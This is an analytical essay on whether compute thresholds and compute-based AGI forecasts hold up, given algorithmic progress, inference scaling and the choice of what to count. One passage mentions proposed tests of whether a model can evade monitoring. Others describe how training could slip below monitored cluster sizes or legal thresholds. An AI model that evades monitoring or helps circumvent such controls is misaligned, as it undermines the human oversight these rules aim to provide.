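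Suppose a forecaster in 2012 had worked out that AGI would take 10^34 FLOP with LSTMs. Dividing by 6.5, the transformer's gain in small experiments, gives 1.5 × 10^33 FLOP. Extrapolating the fitted curves instead gives about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 30,000 times lower. The second figure isn't credible, because it extends a line fitted to tiny models across more than ten orders of magnitude. The first isn't justified either, because it assumes the gain stays the same at larger scales, which the small experiments don't show.

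This problem is milder for estimates in 2020 FLOP, because the transformer was already standard by then. But updating Cotra's medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10^34 FLOP still requires knowing how much compute later inventions save at that scale, and the largest training runs so far have used around 10^27 FLOP.

The choice of reference also changes the apparent speed of progress. If a company trained the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year and changed nothing else, its algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, according to Gundlach and colleagues. They would not appear to improve at all against an ordinary transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues put the mixture-of-experts saving at a factor of two at every scale. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls the first way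 of counting "super confusing", since a single switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 keeps counting as new progress for as long as the models grow.

A forecaster therefore has to name the reference algorithm as well as the reference year, and use savings measured near the scale being forecast. Applying a yearly rate from small models at 10^34 FLOP requires a strong assumption, that the rate still holds at that scale, which is easy to miss when the rate is given as a single number.

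### Whether finding better algorithms takes large compute

If some improvements save little compute until a model is large, researchers may need large training runs to notice the savings. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that this has been true of the biggest advances. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago added three improvements that work at every size to a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. In its review of the literature, the team credits improvements that depend on scale with reductions by a factor of 10 to 50 or more.

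One of Josephson's examples is multi-query attention, a way to reduce the memory a transformer needs. Its inventor tested it in 2019, mostly on small models that had memory to spare, so it showed little benefit. Developers of large models later relied on it.

Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few companies can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s at a leading company, which is far more than most researchers have.

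Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, counts how much compute researchers used to develop methods that later proved useful. He lists 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. For each innovation, he calculates from the original paper the total FLOP used in the experiments and the combined speed of the chips used.

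| Innovation | FLOP in the original experiments | Speed of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | 8.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation (2019) | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s |
| ZeRO, which splits a model's memory across chips (2020) | Negligible | 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run attention (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s |

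About half of the 36 would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model. About half would also have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The transformer provides most of the savings that grow with scale in Gundlach and colleagues' account. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips, and all their experiments took 1/250 of the compute of a single run that the draft international agreement would allow without approval. An improvement whose savings grow with scale can therefore still be obvious at a modest scale. Rebalancing parameters and data was harder to discover. It saved very little at 10^20 FLOP, and Byrnes notes that researchers could only find the mistaken balance by doing many large runs.

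Barnett's catalogue probably understates the compute needed for discovery. It covers published successes and leaves out failed experiments, work inside closed companies and the later, larger runs that showed an idea still worked at scale. It also excludes reinforcement learning and everything else after pretraining. On the other hand, researchers who faced a cap would use their compute more carefully than those in the catalogue did. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop new ones was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and caps that would have made little difference in the past might start to matter.

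### Could a gaming card run human-level AI?

Language models are only a limited guide to how low the requirement could go. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the rebalancing, better core algorithms have saved at most about a factor of ten since 2018. He checked this against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's scores for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. He attributes this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6x), better learning algorithms (5x), code tuned to the chips (2.5x) and better data (8x). These factors are guesses that fit the total, and other combinations would also fit.

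Byrnes expects the large drop to come from a different kind of AI that learns more like a brain. He has argued that a single gaming graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX 4090, could probably run an AI of this kind that can do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. He assumes that people already know how to build such a system and have had a few years to make it efficient.

Byrnes starts with about 10^14 synapses, each passing on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 signals per second. In his report on the brain, Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Byrnes chooses 1 because, on one plausible account, a neuron in the cortex mostly performs simple logical operations.

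He then argues that even this is generous, because a programmer can run the brain's algorithm without simulating its neurons. Similarly, a program that exactly reproduces the circuits of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz, ran poorly on a PC a thousand times faster, while looser imitations ran the same games on ordinary 1990s PCs. Byrnes therefore treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a conservative upper limit, which is slightly more than the RTX 4090's roughly 8 × 10^13.

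The AI's knowledge also has to fit in the card's memory. Byrnes guesses that roughly a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model, such as vocabulary and facts, and that one person's knowledge of this kind would compress to about 10^10 bits. Scaling this to the whole cortex gives 10^11 bits, or around 10 gigabytes, which is only a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He suggests the brain needs so many synapses because each one also does calculations, so the same information may have to be present in a thousand places. The card can read 10 gigabytes about a hundred times a second, which he believes is fast enough for human-speed thought.

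Critics dispute both the arithmetic and the memory.

- A graphics card is fast only on dense blocks of numbers, whereas the brain's connections are sparse. One critic calculates that a dense version would need 10^15 connections, most of them zero, updated 100 times a second. That comes to 10^17 FLOP/s.
- The same critic points out that the card would have to fetch about one byte from memory for each operation. It can fetch 10^12 bytes a second, so 10^14 operations a second would take about 100 cards.
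- An engineer who works on AI chips counts one byte for each of 68 trillion connections. Storing them would take about 960 A100s, at a total cost of perhaps $50 million.
- The researcher known as davidad thinks that learning, as opposed to just running, involves complicated chemistry inside each neuron, and allows about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second. This again gives 10^17 FLOP/s.

Byrnes answers that most of these figures describe a copy of the brain's wiring, which nobody has to build. The engineer conceded that people will probably find something better than such a copy. Byrnes adds that existing models for language, speech and movement need far less memory than 68 terabytes. But those models can't do von Neumann's work, and whatever they lack might need most of the memory. One commenter made this objection, saying that Byrnes had assumed the answer to the hardest part of the question.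 The weights of the best open models now take up about a terabyte, a hundred times his estimate, and even those aren't generally accepted as AGI.

The brain shows that a 20-watt device can learn to do science in a few decades. The rest is conjecture, including the conversion from synapses to FLOP and the assumption that engineers will find an algorithm as good as the brain's. Even so, the critics' figures give little support to the hope that human-level AI will always need a giant data centre. At 10^17 FLOP/s, human-level AI would need about a thousand gaming cards, which many companies could afford.

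### From running to training

Compute thresholds apply to training, and Byrnes is less sure how much compute that would take. Raising a child into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. For present-day AI, Karnofsky put the ratio of training compute to a year of running the model at several hundred million. If a brain-like AI had the human ratio, training it would take as much compute as 20 years at 10^14 FLOP/s, or about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

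That is a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and far below every general compute threshold in current law. One RTX 4090 would take more than 20 years to do that much computation. A hundred cards could do it in about three months, but only if developers found a way to divide the learning among them, which may be hard because a child's experiences come one after another.

This figure is even lower than Cotra's lifetime anchor, which she found implausibly low because, if it were right, some company would already have succeeded. Byrnes can consistently reply that companies have had enough compute for years but lack the algorithm. However, no amount of failure with today's methods would then count against his estimate. He presents the training figure as a puzzle rather than a forecast, and says he has no great explanation for why the two ratios differ so much.

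### When training no longer needs a monitored cluster

A low requirement would be a serious problem for any rule that relies on monitoring large clusters of chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that a training threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay safe. Algorithmic progress undermines both conditions, and eventually developers can train a dangerous model on clusters too small to monitor. If one consumer graphics card were enough, Barnett writes, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

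How soon that happens depends on the rate of progress and on whether that rate holds at small scales. The next table shows how long it would be before modest hardware, running at top speed for a year, could train a model with a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today. The slowest rate comes from Forethought, which used the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate a halving time of about 13 months when training compute stays fixed at 10^18 FLOP. The fastest is Ho's best guess for all kinds of progress in training, including better data.

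| Hardware | 1.9 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year) | 12 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| One gaming card (3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year) | 20 years | 12 years | 6 years |

Faster chips would shorten all of these times. Developers could also link many small clusters, each within the rules, which Barnett lists as a separate threat.

Forethought's conclusion is more hopeful for supporters of a strict cap. If most savings appear only in large runs, a cap also keeps developers from getting them. At the slowest rate in the table, it would take about seven years, instead of a little over four, before a run of 10^22 FLOP could match today's run of 10^24. Even at that rate, nearly all the savings came from the switch to the transformer, which developers can't repeat. However, the evidence comes from pretraining loss. Forethought thinks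 reinforcement learning after pretraining probably depends on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn from success, but it has no measurements to confirm this.

The same reasoning weakens plans that would let training runs grow while holding back research into algorithms. Larger runs make a scale-dependent improvement easier to notice. Forethought suggests that if nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100 at today's scale, and someone would soon find it.

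A model that needs little compute to run poses a separate problem, even if training it still takes a lot. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control every small cluster that could run it, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Byrnes expects the weights of such a model to leak sooner or later, so he thinks the compute needed to run AGI matters as much as the compute needed to train it.

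Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse and finds no clear sign by which governments could tell they had waited too long. He therefore wants them to track chips and keep production concentrated while dangerous models still need large clusters. These measures would do much less to contain the kind of AI Byrnes expects. When Byrnes made his estimate, people had already bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s, apparently mostly for home gaming PCs.

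## How closely training compute tracks capability in today's models

A developer who repeats one training recipe with more compute can predict the new model's pretraining loss quite accurately. A lower loss usually comes with better results on tasks, but training after pretraining can improve those results a lot without changing the loss. Legal compute thresholds rely on comparing models across companies and years, where compute is a much weaker guide to capability because the recipes also differ.

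### From compute to loss

In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted a scaling law to more than 400 language models. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the gap between the loss and its floor was

406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

This formula implies that ten times as much compute narrows the gap by about 30%, if the developer splits the compute optimally between parameters and data.

Developers often train a smaller model on more tokens because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the size of Meta's small Llama 3 model, the formula gives a gap of 0.26. Spending the same 7 × 10^23 FLOP on about 36 billion parameters and 3.4 trillion tokens would give a gap of 0.23. The smaller model therefore does only as well as a balanced one trained with half the compute. The formula's constants would be different for Meta's data, but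 even within one recipe, two models with equal compute can differ this much.

Recipes differ by far more than a factor of two, as Magic's roughly 50-fold saving over a leading Chinese model shows. The largest companies have published too little to allow the same comparison between them. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Anthropic released its own curve in December 2026, but each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the curves. Both charts also plot loss against time instead of compute.

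### From loss to results on tasks

Researchers have tried to use much smaller models to predict the test scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their predictions came within two points on four of eight standard tests but missed by about seven points on average on the other four. The larger misses occurred partly because scores on those four tests fluctuated between successive checkpoints of the same training run.

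The fit looks better when researchers combine many tests into one score. Ivanov used the base model's loss and the release date to predict how 19 open-weight reasoning models scored on Epoch AI's capability index. Together, the two variables accounted for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90). Much of that fit depends on the date, though, because later models score higher at the same loss.

OpenAI's models are the clearest exceptions. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used to argue against relying on loss alone. These figures combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The table adds scores from Ho and colleagues, which are on a different scale.

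| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Ho and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |

One unit on Ho and colleagues' scale equals about 30 points on Anthropic's index, and the two scales give very similar distances between these models. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o1 and o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

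Reinforcement learning explains much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives something like a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. That seems right for these models, because a good base model is useful even with little further training, and nobody knows how much further training could add.

Loss is also a poor predictor of which abilities will appear. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could match abilities to losses only after it had trained the models.

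A company that wanted to look less advanced could also raise its reported loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, Kaplan thinks companies could raise their reported loss with almost no effort and without weakening the model.

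### Across companies and years

Ho and colleagues plotted capability against training compute for models from many developers. Scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but models trained with similar compute can have very different scores. They estimate that, for a single training recipe, ten times as much compute raises capability by 0.39 units, or about 12 points on the Epoch index.

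They estimate that better methods add about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The next table applies this estimate to a developer who trains a model each year with the same compute as GPT-4, using that year's methods.

| Date | Expected capability | Range | Model with a similar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1.6 | – | GPT-4 |
| March 2024 | 1.9 | 1.7 to 2.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
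| March 2025 | 2.2 | 1.8 to 2.6 | o1-mini |
| March 2026 | 2.5 | 1.9 to 3.1 | o3 |

These units are hard to interpret on their own, so Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The scores predicted the logarithm of task length with an R² of 0.85. By that fit, the length of tasks AI systems can complete roughly triples with a year of better methods at fixed compute, and roughly quadruples with ten times as much compute and unchanged methods.

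Growth in training compute explains little of the progress after GPT-4. Capability rose by 0.91 units between GPT-4 and o3, in about two years. Epoch AI estimates that o3 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. By Ho and colleagues' figures, this increase accounts for at most 0.18 units, or about a fifth of the gain. The rest came from better methods, including the long reasoning that o3 does before it answers.

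Most other leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 also used less than three times its compute. The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year over that period, a rate that would multiply their compute by more than 50. So the models trained with the most compute were often not the best ones. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute and did not clearly beat the best models from other companies.

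Capability progress even sped up while the compute behind the best models was growing slowly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when the best score on Epoch's index began to rise almost twice as fast. This roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. The exact date is uncertain, because when Ho and colleagues tried a similar method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. But METR's measure of task length also began to rise about 40% faster in 2024.

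### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 six months later. Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more training compute, although the exact amounts are uncertain. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. To close that gap by increasing compute alone, OpenAI would have needed to train GPT-4.5 with about 28 times as much compute.

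Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining if OpenAI had kept up the hundredfold jumps of earlier GPT generations. Forecasts of GPT-5's compute based on its name, or of its capability based on its compute, would have been badly wrong.

Epoch AI attributes the reversal to the cost of the later stages of training. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. New techniques for reasoning models then made the later stages far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. With the new techniques, it could cut pretraining to $20 million, keep later training at $2 million, and get the same performance. Epoch AI calls this tenfold saving a rough estimate,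 because the data are limited and the saving depends on the test.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, and more time and training material than the company had, while it faced strong competition. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI believed GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and saw this as a disaster. GPT-4.5 scored slightly higher than that model on the combined scale (2.09 to 1.97), so a model with a good overall score can still be weak at the skill customers care about most.

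The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected the reversal to be temporary. The compute used for later training had been easy to multiply because it started so small, but companies could not keep multiplying it for much more than a year before it became a large part of the total.

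### How much compute the models of 2026 used

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said on 4 December that most of the company's 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them considerably less, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. Kaplan repeated the figure the same day. *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial newswire 财联社, also gives it.

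David Sacks's figure for leading models, about 10^27, is at least ten times as high. EconoTimes reports the figure without naming a model or explaining the calculation.

Both statements could be true. McCandlish was describing "most" Claude models, so others could be larger, and said nothing about other companies. Sacks may have meant Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, or the largest models of OpenAI, Google or xAI.

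Outsiders can't settle the matter, because companies rarely publish their training compute totals. IT之家 reports that McCandlish acknowledged that releasing Anthropic's figures would hurt the company competitively, but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though the company can't see their totals either. If Anthropic matched a rival's 10^27 FLOP model using 10^26 FLOP, its methods would be worth 0.39 units more, or about 16 months of progress at Ho and colleagues' central rate.

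Without published totals, outsiders must estimate training compute from the price of using a model and guesses about the developer's chips. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who makes such estimates, described an earlier guess that Anthropic had trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, using roughly 50,000 H100s. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov considered that Anthropic might have used half as many chips and trained in 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit arithmetic, which H100s perform twice as fast. Each change halves the estimate, so together they reduce it to about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

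The second change does not affect the number of chips or the length of the run. A regulator who confirmed both but didn't know the number format could still misjudge the training compute by a factor of two, enough to move a model across the 10^26 threshold. The difference can be larger on newer chips. Nesov says NVIDIA's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

Companies may also mean different things by "training compute". For example, a developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI finds it unclear whether the smaller model's total should then include the larger model's training compute. Until companies publish totals for named models and explain what they counted, readers cannot really treat 10^26 and 10^27 as competing estimates of the same quantity.

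### A good correlation and a bad cut-off

Even with accurate totals for training compute, a regulator would still have the harder problem of telling dangerous models from harmless ones. Compute can be a poor guide to that difference even if it correlates well with capability overall.

Here are ten invented models. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when its capability score passes 136.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
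|---|---|---|
| A | 10^23 | 98 |
| B | 3 × 10^23 | 108 |
| C | 10^24 | 106 |
| D | 3 × 10^24 | 121 |
| E | 10^25 | 118 |
| F | 3 × 10^25 | 138 |
| G | 8 × 10^25 | 143 |
| H | 1.6 × 10^26 | 131 |
| I | 3 × 10^26 | 134 |
| J | 10^27 | 148 |

The correlation between the logarithm of compute and capability is 0.93, so compute accounts for 87% of the variation. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points, the same as in Ho and colleagues' estimate. F, G and J are dangerous. This is what a regulator would get from three possible thresholds:

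| Models above | Dangerous models covered | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The threshold of 10^26 covers one dangerous model and two harmless ones, and misses two other dangerous models. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 exempts no harmless models.

The high correlation comes mostly from comparing very small models with very large ones. Models A and J differ by a factor of 10,000 in compute, so a threshold isn't needed to tell them apart. Among the five largest models, the correlation is only 0.34. Ivanov's R² of 0.90 calls for similar caution because it comes from models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters.

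Real models show the same pattern. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute, as with F and H. The frontier Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP are like G.

Capability scores are uncertain, so testing would not give regulators an exact cutoff either. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. That interval corresponds to almost a fourfold difference in compute.

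The example supports setting a legal filter's threshold well below the compute of the first models that cause concern. In this invented case, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP catches every dangerous model, with two unnecessary examinations. But if methods improve by 0.3 units a year, then after two years a run the size of D's would use less compute than the threshold and still produce a dangerous model, with a score of about 139.

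McCandlish similarly concludes that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP may miss capable models, and that regulators should also look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic's preferred threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably bring more of its own models under regulation. Kaplan would add tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, with independent auditors inside the companies to check the results. These measures would catch a model like G, but most can be used only once the model exists.

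### From a capability back to an amount of compute

AGI forecasters use the relation in reverse, estimating how much compute a given level of capability requires. A small error in capability then becomes a large error in compute, because each additional unit of capability multiplies the compute required by a constant factor.

Suppose two researchers define AGI at levels half a unit apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, slightly less than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Reaching the higher level would take about 20 times as much compute with the same methods. People who use GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 might not think the two definitions are very different.

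The estimate also depends on how much each increase in compute helps. Suppose that AGI lies one unit above a model whose training compute is known. Ho and colleagues' three Llama families give these answers for a developer who changes nothing but compute:

| Capability gained from ten times as much compute | Compute needed for one more unit |
|---|---|
| 0.46 units (Llama 2) | 150 times as much |
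| 0.39 units (average of the three families) | 380 times as much |
| 0.28 units (Llama 3.1) | 4,200 times as much |

A forecaster can report this as a range, as Cotra and Davidson did. But nobody has worked out where AGI lies on the scale. Ho and colleagues warn that they can't say what a score of 3 means in practice, and that their tests probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The scores also don't measure a system's speed or price, both of which matter under an economic definition of AGI.

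A single score also hides differences in skill. Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests software repair, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. Two systems with the same training compute and overall capability could therefore differ in whether they meet a definition of AGI that requires competence at every task.

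## Which computation should be counted

A developer can justify several totals for a model's training compute, because much of the computation that makes the model capable happens outside the main training run. Comparing models by training compute assumes that each model has only one total.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to measure pretraining alone, which puts this model below the European threshold of 10^25. Adding the reinforcement learning gives 1.2 × 10^25, which puts it above. The weights, and any danger they pose, are the same under both counts. With ten times as much compute at both stages, the choice of count would also determine whether the model exceeds California's threshold of 10^26.

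California's SB 53 and the European Commission's guidelines both count compute beyond the original training run. SB 53's definition, which the California Department of Technology quotes in full, covers the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The European Commission (2025) sets a general rule of counting "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", without naming reinforcement learning. Its guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

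### One model, many totals

The two texts differ on other kinds of computation. The table continues the example with invented amounts for a model that uses 10^11 parameters per token.

| Computation | FLOP | Europe's 10^25 threshold | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Writing private synthetic data with a larger model | 2 × 10^24 | Counts | Not mentioned |
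| Training that larger model | 1.2 × 10^26 | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Experiments and failed attempts | 3 × 10^25 | Excluded if only people learned from them | Not mentioned |
| A year of use by customers | 2 × 10^25 | Excluded | Not mentioned |

The European total is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the items that SB 53 names come to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting everything gives about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 23 times the pretraining figure and above California's threshold.

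The computation in reinforcement learning can also be counted in more than one way, because a model can write many more attempts at a task than it learns from. By the operation counts behind 6ND, writing a token takes a third as much computation as learning from it. If the model learns from only one in ten of the tokens it writes, just 0.9 × 10^24 of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP goes into adjusting the weights. Counting only that part of the reinforcement learning lowers the model's total to 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, again below the European threshold.

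The Commission uses both a narrow and a broad count. For models without systemic risk, "training compute" means only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A provider must use the broader cumulative total to decide whether a model crosses the 10^25 threshold.

A simple sum of FLOP also gives reinforcement learning and pretraining the same weight, though a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than a FLOP of pretraining. The small amounts of reinforcement learning that developers used in 2024 brought large gains. But xAI reportedly used about as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining, roughly 10^26 FLOP, and Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, sees no great improvement from it.

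Synthetic data is text that a model generates for use in training. It helps because good human text is scarce, and because a developer can have a strong model generate many proofs or programs, check them and keep the ones that work. The Commission also counts the compute used to generate the rejected ones. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total, since the developer needed them all to find those 10.

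The compute used to generate synthetic data is exempt if anyone can download the data, because a provider may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. A developer just above the threshold could therefore drop below it by publishing its synthetic data, though most would probably rather keep the data from their competitors. Counting is harder when a team generates data for several models and uses a different part of it in each. The guidelines don't explain how to divide the compute among the models.

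Distillation produces the largest gap in the table. The small model gets much of the benefit of the larger model's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP training run, but the European total leaves that run out and includes only the compute used to generate the larger model's outputs. If the developer had instead trimmed the large model and continued training from its weights, the guidelines would have included the whole original run. Two small models of similar ability could therefore have totals that differ about tenfold, depending on whether the developer used the large model's text or its weights.

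A distilled model's compute total could reasonably exclude the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. Otherwise, a tiny model trained on a few thousand of the larger model's outputs would have an enormous total. But that argument is about fairness to the makers of small models, and excluding the compute doesn't make a capable distilled model any safer.

SB 53 doesn't mention distillation, but its definition of a "frontier developer" does address fine-tuning. The developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold, so a start-up that makes small changes to another company's frontier model doesn't qualify.

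Experiments raise capability by teaching researchers what works, but the Commission leaves out compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as research that leads to a more efficient training method or a failed attempt to make synthetic data. It also leaves out safety tests and the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The exemption for lessons learnt by humans may be hard to apply now that AI systems do a growing share of AI research. If an AI agent runs the experiments and uses the results to improve the next training run, the exemption arguably no longer applies, and the developer would have to decide which of thousands of experiments contributed.

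Forecasters face the same choice with biological anchors. A child inherits the results of evolution without repeating it, much as a distilled model inherits some of what a larger one learned. The lifetime anchor, about 10^24 FLOP before Cotra's adjustments, leaves out the computation that produced this inheritance, while the evolution anchor, about 10^41, includes all of it, even evolution's failures. The two differ by about 17 orders of magnitude, far more than the totals in any legal dispute over what to include.

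### Adding it up in practice

Once a developer knows what to include, it can calculate the total from the model's design, with 6ND or a similar formula, or from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

In this formula, N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the top speed of each chip and U the utilisation, or the share of that speed the chips achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, a model is trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the training takes 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Utilisation is harder to estimate for reinforcement learning, because chips generating text one token at a time are idle for much of the time while data is loaded from memory.

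The European guidelines count all operations equally, so switching to a faster number format doesn't change a run's legal size. They also accept estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10^25 and still met that standard. That margin is small next to the 23-fold spread in the table, so it matters mainly for models very close to the threshold.

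By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model, which relies on a compute count. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Counting the compute used for synthetic data or distillation would make the total a better guide to capability, but it would also make the test harder to apply in advance, more complicated, and harder to check. For example, a cloud company that can confirm a customer's chip use can't easily tell which model generated the customer's data.

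### Longer reasoning in place of a larger run

To some extent, a developer can choose between a larger training run and more inference compute, which lets the finished model reason for longer.

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI studied the trade-off between training compute and inference compute. According to Ord's summary of the evidence, a 10-fold increase in inference compute can improve performance by the same amount as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. The gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

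The range widens quickly as inference compute grows. Raising it a thousandfold is worth a 27-fold increase in pretraining compute at the low rate and a thousandfold increase at the high rate. Suppose AGI would take 10^30 FLOP of training if the system answered quickly. Allowing it a thousand times as much inference compute would lower the training requirement to between 10^27 and 4 × 10^28 FLOP, provided the gains didn't level off first. A forecast of AGI's training compute that leaves out the inference budget is therefore uncertain by up to a factor of 1,000 for this reason alone.

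The rate depends on the task. Long reasoning helps most where a system can check its answers, as in mathematics and programming, and on problems that also take people a long time. It helps much less with recalling a fact, because a model that never learned the fact usually can't work it out.

The compute a program uses after training can greatly affect its performance. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's 2017 Go program, had a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible continuations before each move. The same network, with the same training compute, had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a professional. By the standard rating formula, the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with it.

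### What this does to thresholds

Ord's argument about the law follows from this exchange. At a rate near the middle of the range, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below every general threshold in force for the most advanced models, might use 10,000 times as much inference compute and perform like a model trained with 10^27. At the low rate, it would perform like one trained with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold but below California's. Increases of this size are possible. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute on a task as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

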